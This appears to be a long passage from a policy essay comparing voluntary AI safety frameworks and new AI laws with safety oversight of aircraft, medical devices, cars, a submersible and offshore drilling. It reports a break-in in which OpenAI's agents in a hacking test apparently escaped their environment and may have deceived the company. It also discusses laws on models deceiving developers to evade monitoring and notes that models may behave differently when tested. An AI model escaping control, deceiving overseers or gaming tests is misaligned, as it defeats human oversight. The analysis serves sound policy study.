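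## Voluntary frameworks have no certifying regulator: does that weaken the comparison?

The laws that Amodei and GovAI want would need someone to enforce them, and nobody in the United States had that job when AI developers published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024. The lack of an enforcer is the most obvious objection to comparing AI developers with Boeing.

### What a regulator needs before it can delegate

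Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft depended on a regulator with authority to delegate. Before the FAA could let Boeing's employees approve parts of the 737 MAX, Congress had to require by law that airliners be approved, and the FAA had to write the standard they must meet. The agency also kept the power to refuse a certificate or take back the authority it had delegated. After the second crash, it grounded the 737 MAX, and American airlines could not fly the aircraft again for 20 months, regardless of Boeing's view of its safety.

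The voluntary AI frameworks began without any delegation of public authority. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI on the FAA's model, said that any American company could then legally train a model of any size, at any level of risk. When OpenAI judged its models against its own thresholds, it had no delegated authority that anyone could revoke, so "delegated certification" is the wrong name for what AI developers do.

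The same proposal gives an idea of how much would have to exist first. A developer would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing. During training, the regulator would list requirements for release, the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one, and the regulator would check the results. The regulator would have to write that list before it could delegate any of the checking, and *Certified Safe* counts writing it among the main obstacles because the requirements would have to be specific, testable and complete.

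### Does the missing regulator help the developers' case?

Some people could conclude that the comparison with Boeing fails. On this view, Boeing's double role was dangerous because the public trusted the FAA's approval, and airlines and pilots relied on it without knowing how much of the work behind it Boeing had done. AI customers have no certificate to rely on, so a developer can't mislead them in that way.

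Misplaced trust in the certificate caused only some of the damage. Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would react came from the company judging its own work, and it would have been just as wrong without a certificate. The Therac-25 is a clearer test. The FDA had never approved it in the way the FAA approves an aircraft, yet AECL still told hospitals that the machine could not have harmed patients in the way they suspected.

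AI customers probably also have something official to trust. Developers publicise that government institutes have tested their models, and this can sound like approval to someone who doesn't know that those institutes have no power to refuse a model.

Others conclude that the AI case is worse than Boeing's, because there isn't even a weakened regulator. *The Voluntary Brake*, published in the newsletter theaimonitor, argues that AI lacks "final authority", the power to enforce a limit when a company has strong reasons to carry on. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. The consumer group Public Citizen replied, in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, that the break-in should end the illusion that such initiatives can substitute for government.

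This conclusion holds only if a weak regulator is better than none, which the Cato Institute disputes. The evidence from the 737 MAX is mixed. According to the House committee, the FAA estimated in December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA left the aircraft in service, and the Ethiopian crash followed three months later. But it then grounded the fleet and examined the redesign before letting the aircraft fly again. theaimonitor concedes that outsiders may not yet be competent enough to have full power to stop AI development, and that weak oversight can produce "paper safety".

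*Certified Safe* describes an older case in which the missing power clearly mattered. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The FDA sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug, but no law required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it until Congress passed one in 1938.

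A simple toxicity test would have saved those people, and an official who could demand one would have been useful even without much expertise. Nobody has a test that simple for a frontier AI model, so the case for giving an inexpert regulator the same power over AI is weaker.

The lack of a certifying regulator matters to one part of the critics' argument, the claim that no other safeguard makes up for AI developers judging their own evidence, though it doesn't make developers better or worse judges. Whether that claim holds depends on what else restrains developers, and such restraints vary greatly among industries without prior approval.

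### Cars: no approval, but a binding standard

American carmakers certify their own cars, so they are a closer match to AI developers than Boeing is. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the federal standards and can order recalls.

Congress set up this system in 1966, when about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By 2023 the figure was about 1.3. Some of the improvement came from seat-belt laws, better roads and better medicine rather than the standards, but an industry can evidently become much safer without anyone approving its products in advance.

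The car system has also failed in a way that resembles the 737 MAX case. For about a decade, General Motors received complaints about a weak ignition switch in some of its small cars. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. According to an inquiry GM commissioned, its engineers classed the stalling as a customer convenience issue, not a safety issue, so few people there treated it as urgent. NHTSA staff looked at the airbag failures twice but did not open a formal investigation. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

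As with MCAS, a mild rating kept people from doing the work that would have shown it was wrong. A regulator's power to order recalls is of little use while the manufacturer controls the information that would justify one, and AI developers control even more of the equivalent information. But GM could neither rewrite the federal braking standard when a new model was about to miss it nor refuse a recall, whereas a developer with a purely voluntary framework can do the equivalent of both.

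### The Titan: no outside body at all

The Titan was a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. On June 18, 2023, its carbon-fibre hull imploded during a dive, killing all five people on board. One of them was Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, which had developed and operated the vessel.

Builders of deep-diving submersibles normally hire a classification society, a private body that checks the design and construction against published rules. OceanGate chose not to, explaining in 2019 that most accidents come from operators' mistakes, which classification does not prevent, and that explaining every new idea to outsiders would hold back innovation. AI developers have similarly argued that regulators can't keep up.

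The US Coast Guard concluded in its August 2025 report that OceanGate could have prevented the accident. The company's design, testing and maintenance were inadequate. In 2022 its own monitoring system recorded signs of hull damage, which OceanGate did not investigate properly before diving again. The Coast Guard also found that managers used dismissals and threats of dismissal to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. OceanGate fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, in 2018 after he criticised the vessel. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and the Coast Guard called the slow handling of his complaint a missed opportunity. It also blamed inadequate regulation of novel vessels.

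The Titan submersible is evidence that letting a company judge its own safety can be dangerous even when no one is relying on an official approval. Its passengers signed waivers stating that no regulatory body had approved or certified the vessel, but they still had no way to judge the hull.

One accident at one small company can't show how often unclassed vessels fail. Will Kohnen, who led an industry committee on submersibles, said after the accident that only ten vessels in the world could dive as deep as the Titan, and that the Titan was the only one without certification. This comparison is only suggestive, because if one of the ten was going to fail for a reason unrelated to certification, there was a 1 in 10 chance that it would be the Titan.

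OceanGate also turned down a classification service that existed, whereas an AI developer that wanted its model classed in 2023 could not have found an equivalent body with settled rules. But most of the people who died on the Titan had agreed to a risky trip, while Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test.

### How voluntary the frameworks still are

In 2023 a frontier developer was in much the same legal position as OceanGate. By December 2026, governments in the United States and Europe had taken over parts of the assurance work. The table shows the three main laws, with the five assurance roles in its lower half.

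| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
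| Sets the standard | Developer | Developer | Law and code in outline; developer fills in risk levels |
| Produces the evidence | Developer | Developer | Developer, with some outside evaluators |
| Judges the evidence | Developer; the state can judge whether it kept its promises | Developer; the state can judge whether it kept its promises | Developer first; the EU's AI Office can review |
| Decides on release | Developer | Developer | Developer |
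| Can stop or recall | Developer | Developer | Developer or European Commission |

#### California

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders check the claims.

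SB 53 then required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and banned misleading statements about whether they have done so, as Fortune (2026) reported. The framework must deal with catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law does not prescribe any particular standards, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, so the state can't require a company to adopt a good framework.

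This gives developers a reason to promise less, because the attorney general might enforce any commitment they publish. But the penalties are small enough that this may not influence developers much. According to the law firm O'Melveny, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

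In an early attempt to use SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards in its framework. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous. Before the law, that argument would have ended the matter, but someone outside the company may now judge it, though only after the model's release. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for legal compliance, so which text the state can enforce could be disputed.

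#### The break-in that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious test of SB 53's incident reporting, and the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a "critical safety incident". Three categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

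OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often need a full investigation to know whether these conditions hold, when the purpose of a report is to alert them to something that needs investigating.

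Even when a company must report an incident, the people who could use the information might not get it. California's statute exempts the reports from public records law. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Under such a system, AECL would have had to tell the government about the Therac-25 accident in Hamilton, but hospital staff in Yakima might still not have heard about it.

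Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

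OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, then asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but it would at least have required OpenAI to hire auditors.

Besides relying on incident reports, the state has taken OpenAI to court. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena on the company in September and sued it in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News'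 *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these accusations. But public nuisance is a very old legal idea, and a state can evidently sue an AI developer without a detailed AI statute.

Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that premature rules could lock in bad policy while delay could leave people exposed, and that disclosure helps with both problems. They also want more reporting of serious incidents and better outside evaluation. Their case is reasonable, though one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the earlier California report, has since moved to Anthropic.

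#### New York and Illinois

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. An amendment signed the following March brought it close to California's SB 53, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The act gives developers less time to report an incident than SB 53 does, and it sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Its duties begin in January 2027, so New York had nothing to enforce in December 2026. Under both laws, the developer makes every decision about release.

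Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) points out that no other American jurisdiction does this. The law therefore moves part of the judging from the company to a private auditor, though not to a regulator.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes furthest of these laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also give the office internal documents on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were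 already on the market.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each model by the time of release. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

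The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The largest fine for the company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

Europe's system is closest to the American one for cars. Companies certify their own compliance with a binding standard, without needing approval before release, and regulators can order a recall. The standard is much looser than a rule about brakes, though, because the code lets developers define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, subject to the AI Office's review. The law also concerns models that companies place on the European market, so it is debatable how far it applies to an unreleased model, like one of the two in the Hugging Face attack.

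The AI Office may still learn things about American developers that American officials do not know. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement.

#### The US federal government

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the autumn of 2026. Federal policy has mostly focused on limiting state regulation. In 2025 the House passed a ban on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed it. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 seeking to preempt state AI laws, and in March 2026 he urged Congress to adopt uniform rules, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and California was suing OpenAI eleven months after the order.

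The Center for AI Standards and Innovation relies on voluntary agreements, as Tech Policy Press notes, so it shifts only some of the evidence-gathering away from developers. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing the duties they impose, frontier developers in the United States would have roughly the same obligations as in 2023, plus whatever Europe required.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. This consensus makes a federal law like SB 53 more likely than one modelled on the FAA. Such a law would require every developer to follow its own framework but let each decide what to commit to in it.

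### What negligence law adds

Courts can hold a developer to a standard it did not write. In American negligence law, someone who harms another person is liable if they failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because a court may treat them as evidence of what reasonable care involves. One of the paper's four authors works at Hugging Face, though they wrote it before the break-in.

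The main precedent is a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried receivers, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost very little compared with the cargo. Under this ruling, following common practice is no defence if the whole industry is careless.

The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would lower the chance of a $2 billion loss by one percentage point. It saves 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million on average, so a careful company would pay for it.

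For AI, Kierans and colleagues look to the voluntary risk guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. A 2024 supplement to that guidance suggests that companies plan how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues think many frontier developers have no such plan and may already be breaching a duty of care. Their claim now looks overstated, because most of the frameworks that METR examined set conditions for halting deployment. Even if a developer had breached its duty, no one could sue over the breach unless it caused harm.

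The larger difficulty for a victim is proving that the missing precaution caused the harm, because most of the evidence is inside the company. A proposed EU directive would have helped claimants get documents about high-risk AI systems, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits come too late to prevent all harm. A judge or jury would take over judging the evidence only after an accident, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what the developer could pay.

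Like SB 53, negligence law gives companies a reason to promise less, because a broken promise is good evidence for a plaintiff. But the tugboat ruling limits how much a developer gains by promising less. A company that promised nothing would still owe reasonable care, and a victim's lawyers could point to the precautions in its competitors' frameworks to argue that the company should have taken them too.

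## Differences in the technology and in the evidence

A judge who asks whether a developer took reasonable care has to decide how much risk was reasonable. Aviation regulators settled that question decades ago, but it remains open for AI. AI also differs from airliners and radiation machines in ways that no change in the law would remove. Some make the past failures a poorer guide to AI developers, while others only make aviation's remedies hard to copy.

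### No agreed level of acceptable risk

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, one in a billion flight hours, to British regulators who worked on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. They thought that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the one in 10 million equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

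According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulators also use numbers, treating a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which set no limit on how likely a model is to cause harm. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five frameworks in early 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance and called its wording "vague and discretionary".

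Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have taken over society's decision about how much risk to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it, and thought that in a democracy technical experts should only do the first. An AI developer that sets its own risk threshold does both, even if it measures honestly.

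The one-in-a-billion figure came from officials making rough estimates, which doesn't fit well with Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that American safety limits mostly came from broad democratic deliberation. But those officials worked for a public authority, and manufacturers could not change the figure the way an AI developer can change its own threshold.

Many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds relative to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps shifting, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each of ten releases is 10 percent riskier than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6), though no single increase looks large.

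### A product with no fixed use

Khlaaf and Myers West, whose main concern is military use, also argue that nobody can evaluate a product's safety without knowing what it is for. A type certificate covers a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, and no such certificate exists for vehicles in general. In the same way, a model's scores on puzzles and general tasks do not show that it is fit to help choose military targets.

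Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, first issued in 2023, proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. This describes the conditions in which a car should work, such as certain roads and weather. She argues that without something similar, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its risks to be tractable to evaluate.

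*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of how much a model's reliability depends on its use. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. Someone with nine tasks like those in the first test for every one like those in the second could expect about 87 percent correct answers, compared with about 59 percent if the proportions were reversed.

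Zhao also gives an example of a claim about a specific use, in which a company might accept a model for billing disputes only if it had 95 percent confidence that serious failures would occur in fewer than 2.5 percent of conversations. A bank or hospital could apply this part of aviation's method now.

Khlaaf and Myers West's method is less useful against the dangers that frontier frameworks cover, because someone who wants help with a weapon will not keep to the approved uses. They regard many worries about dangerous capabilities as speculative, but the Hugging Face break-in made that view harder to hold about hacking. The break-in also supports their method, however, because OpenAI was running its models in a specific environment for a specific purpose, and a thorough study of what could go wrong there might have found how the models could get out.

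### Models that change and failures that are hard to trace

The FAA expects a company that modifies an approved aircraft to at least assess whether the existing safety analysis still applies. An AI developer can alter its product far more often. Zhao points out that test results apply to a whole configuration, including the model's weights, its standing instructions, its filters and the sources it can search. Changing any of these can make the old results less relevant. The EU's code of practice asks developers to leave a safety margin for improvements made after testing, but Ziosi and colleagues say that companies often leave it out.

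Boeing also made this mistake when it strengthened MCAS without repeating the failure analysis. AI developers change their models more often, which gives them more opportunities to repeat it. However, a developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over an aircraft maker because it can replace every copy at once, although nobody can recall a model whose weights are free to download.

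Barkett and colleagues concede that their framework comes from physical engineering, where failures are easier to trace. Engineers could inspect the space shuttle's seals, measure the damage and reconstruct what had happened. With AI, people often cannot tell whether odd behaviour is normal or a warning. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct problems they cannot detect.

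The Hugging Face break-in suggests that AI failures are harder to explain than to reconstruct. Investigators could count the agents that had taken part, but it is much harder to say why the models behaved that way or to prove that retraining has removed the tendency. Neural networks cannot be repaired as simply as AECL repaired the Therac-25's counter.

Normalization of deviance is also hard to identify in a new industry because it requires a norm to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues note that practices a mature industry would consider deviant can become the standard in a new one. An investigator might therefore find no drift at an AI developer because its practices were never stricter.

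### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests, drawn at random from real use, without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials that find no side effects, because finding none does not prove that the drug has none. For the model, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses.

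| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day this allows at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column gives upper bounds, and the true number could be zero. If one use counted as one flight hour, the bound after 10,000 tests without a failure would be 300,000 times higher than the limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. That comparison is harsh on AI because most AI failures are wrong answers, while the aircraft limit covers only deadly failures. But a developer would need the 3 billion failure-free tests in the last row to show by testing alone that deadly failures were as rare as one in a billion uses.

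Boeing could not have shown through flight tests alone that catastrophic failures were rare enough, because flying 3 billion hours would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers instead combine the known failure rates of individual parts and design backups so that no single failure is catastrophic. The FAA also says that meeting the numerical target is not enough without engineering judgement. AI developers can put backups around a model, but they cannot break the model itself down into parts with known failure rates, so they lack this method as well as tests.

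### Why tests are not a random sample of use

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires that the tests behind bounds like these be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Safety tests often meet neither requirement.

Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that measure how often faults cause trouble. A tester looking for faults picks difficult or suspicious requests, so the results are little help in estimating how often faults cause trouble in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 requests from real users. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. They may be closer to what attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.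 Unless there is reason to think that the tests resemble real use, finding no failures in them gives no upper bound on how often the model will fail in use.

Testers also write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. In one of Kaur's examples, each group contains 25 related requests with a correlation of 0.1 between their results. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 10,000 tests are equivalent to roughly 2,900 independent ones. The ceiling at a billion uses rises from 300,000 failures a day to about a million.

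Attackers deliberately search for requests that get past a model's safeguards, and once someone finds a rare one that works, others can copy it. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Is a weak test better than waiting?

Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on safety goals "can take years or decades". Defenders of present testing can reply that the models are already in use and would have no assurance while waiting for aviation-grade standards. Khlaaf and Myers West want armed forces to keep their existing safety standards and hold AI to them. This answers the objection well for weapons, where a government can decline to use a model, but it does little for people who already use one at work.

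Kaur's results support part of the reply. If a harm occurs in 1 of every 100 responses, 299 independent tests will miss it less than 5 percent of the time. Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. Testing with a fixed set of requests would require about 4,400 harmless responses, and no harmful ones, to reduce the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by the same factor.

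The calculation works only if the team knows how often its methods succeed, so it must first try them on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. For the rarest and worst harms, Kaur concludes that no feasible test set would be large enough and that other evidence is needed.

Developers can use a standard that falls between aviation's and none at all. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies established safety methods to safety cases for frontier models, using deceptive models and biological and other weapons as examples. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) also find the older principles usable, though they think fast-changing systems urgently need new measurements. A weak test is better than none if the developer reports how weak it is. Publishing the number of tests, the number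 of failures and the upper bound would take very little effort.

### Which differences weaken the warning

Collman and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that even a disastrous bridge collapse will not kill a billion people. They think nobody knows the equivalent limit for frontier AI. The size of the possible harm makes the erosion of a company's checks more dangerous, though not more likely. It also rules out part of aviation's remedy, which is to correct a product after an accident, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. That works only when society can survive the accident and understand it.

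AI developers are openly concerned about risk, which is the best reason to expect them to do better than Boeing or AECL. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI safety is a recognised field, that the main developers employ large safety teams, and that some of them are among the most prominent in warning about the danger. AECL, by contrast, left programming errors out of its safety analysis. A company that expects its product to be dangerous is more likely to investigate an odd result, and OpenAI's pauses suggest that this concern can affect decisions.

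However, Barkett and colleagues add that for some developers, talking about safety is "part of the commercial identity", so it may attract customers and staff even if their safety checks are poor. Collman and colleagues argue that because Anthropic has warned of catastrophe, it cannot easily call its contribution to the risk negligible, and should publish an estimate of it.

This concern weakens the warning but does not cancel it. Because AI failures are hard to trace, the older cases are a less reliable guide to what erosion would look like, but this is no reason to expect less of it. Models also have no fixed use and change quickly, which mainly limits the remedy. A regulator could not approve a model once for every purpose, as the FAA approves an aircraft design, but it could still require new evidence for each important use and each major change. The warning is stronger because there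 is no agreed level of acceptable risk. Aviation's remedy for this can be copied at least in part, because a public body can set a limit before anyone knows how to prove that a model meets it.

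## What the reforms changed, and what was later undone

A public limit on risk does little good if the company that has to meet it also decides whether it has done so. After the Therac-25, Deepwater Horizon and 737 MAX accidents, the US government took some of the authority to judge compliance away from companies, or from officials with a stake in the industry's growth, but it has since given part of that authority back.

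### Five questions about independence

It is easy to call an assessor independent. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's certification unit as "an independent group within the company", though its members work for Boeing. Five questions give a better idea:

- Who selects the assessor?
- Who pays the assessor?
- Who can dismiss the assessor?
- Who sees the raw data?
- Who can refuse approval?

Assessors have reason to please whoever selects them, pays them and can dismiss them. They also need the raw data, because even a fearless assessor can judge only what they receive, and Boeing did not send the FAA its ten-second simulator result. Finally, assessors need the power to refuse approval, since without it they can only give advice.

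The test can reveal that an assessor depends on the company, but it can't show that an independent assessor is competent. The MMS official who approved BP's deep plug was a public employee with the power to refuse, but he did not know enough to question it.

### Medical devices: a second route to the regulator

During the Therac-25 overdoses, the FDA depended largely on AECL for reports of injuries. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 gave it another source by requiring hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths and serious injuries that a device might have caused. They had to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They also had to send the FDA a summary of their reports every six months, which Congress later changed to once a year.

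Under these rules, the hospital in Marietta would still have reported its suspicions to AECL first, because its patient survived. But its summary would have reached the FDA by January 1986, two months before the first overdose in Tyler.

The Act also let the FDA order recalls, and it defined the "substantial equivalence" that AECL had claimed for the Therac-25. If a new device works differently from the older one, its maker must show that the new device is as safe and raises no different safety questions. Replacing protective circuits with software seems to count as working differently. In 1996 the FDA added rules on how makers control the design of their devices, including the software.

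The Therac-25 accidents probably contributed to these changes without being the main cause. Gaps in hospital reporting affected all kinds of devices, and by 1990 Congress was also worried about the Björk–Shiley heart valve, which had fractured inside hundreds of patients. Leveson and Turner credit the FDA with improving its reporting system and extending its guidelines to software after the accidents, but this sequence doesn't prove that the accidents caused the changes. The link is most plausible for software, because the FDA published a draft policy on it in 1987, the year of the last overdose.

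A device's maker still selects and pays the people who test it, and holds most of the data. The 1990 law made the FDA more independent by giving it information from people the maker did not employ.

The FDA later partly undid that gain. From the late 1990s it let some device makers report well-understood problems in summaries that did not appear in its public database, and it ended the practice only in 2019, after journalists had revealed its scale. Until then, a doctor with one odd case could search the database and wrongly conclude that nobody else had seen the problem, the same false impression AECL had given the staff in Yakima.

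### Offshore drilling: one order undone by another

The Interior Department began dividing MMS in May 2010, within weeks of the blowout, and by late 2011 had replaced it with three agencies. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leased the seabed, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected the rigs, and a revenue office collected the royalties.

Dividing the Minerals Management Service separated the inspectors from revenue collection but not from politics, since the leasing and safety bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary. The National Commission had wanted Congress to create a safety agency with a fixed-term director, who would have been harder to remove for slowing drilling, but Congress did not. Because an interior secretary had made the division by order, a later one could reverse much of it the same way.

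The department also made operators run safety and environmental management systems, which MMS had been promoting since 1991. An operator must identify hazards, set procedures, train its staff and audit the results. Operators write these programmes themselves, much as AI developers write their frameworks, but they must follow an American Petroleum Institute standard that the department made binding, and the regulator can penalise them.

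The audits are weak in how auditors are selected and paid. A rule issued in 2013 requires an accredited outside auditor to lead them, but the operator hires and pays that auditor. An organisation that the American Petroleum Institute had set up became an accrediting body. However, the regulator receives the results and can order corrections.

In 2016 the safety bureau issued a rule that only outside firms it had approved could verify blowout preventers. The bureau dropped the approval requirement in 2019, before the requirement took effect, and let operators choose among firms with suitable qualifications.

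On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Order 3451, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, which reunited leasing and safety enforcement in one agency. The order leaves royalties with the revenue office, which reports to a different assistant secretary, so it does not recreate the conflict between collecting money and enforcing safety that people most often blamed for MMS's failures.

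The Department of the Interior's main reason for merging the two bureaus is efficiency. It argues that they duplicated leadership, computer systems and support staff, and spent too much effort on coordination. It also expects a single agency to consider safety more consistently, from leasing to the dismantling of old platforms. The department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks".

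Officials who had examined drilling regulation after the 2010 disaster objected to the merger before it was final. Stevenson reported in April that they considered the Obama administration's changes necessary and did not want them undone. In July, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) noted their warnings that the merger could harm both safety and environmental oversight.

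The department answers that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' mistakes, not how MMS was organised. That is a fair account of the blowout itself, but it leaves out the missing rules, which MMS's conflict of interest probably does more to explain.

The department also points to the more than 12,000 inspections it carries out each year, about nine for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures it oversees. The number of inspections is little indication of their quality. MMS had inspected the Deepwater Horizon less than three weeks before the explosion.

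Much depends on who prevails in the new agency when an inspector wants to stop work on a lease that a colleague has just sold. The order gives the director nine months to settle the structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety enforcement. It also lists the administration's "energy dominance" goals among the merger's aims, which gives the director a reason to favour production.

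The merger gives up some independence, though less than a full return to MMS would have. In the order, the department does not attribute any accident or missed hazard to the separation, and it did not test the merged arrangement first. The merger therefore looks more like an erosion of the reform than a reversal based on evidence.

### What the 2020 Act changed at Boeing

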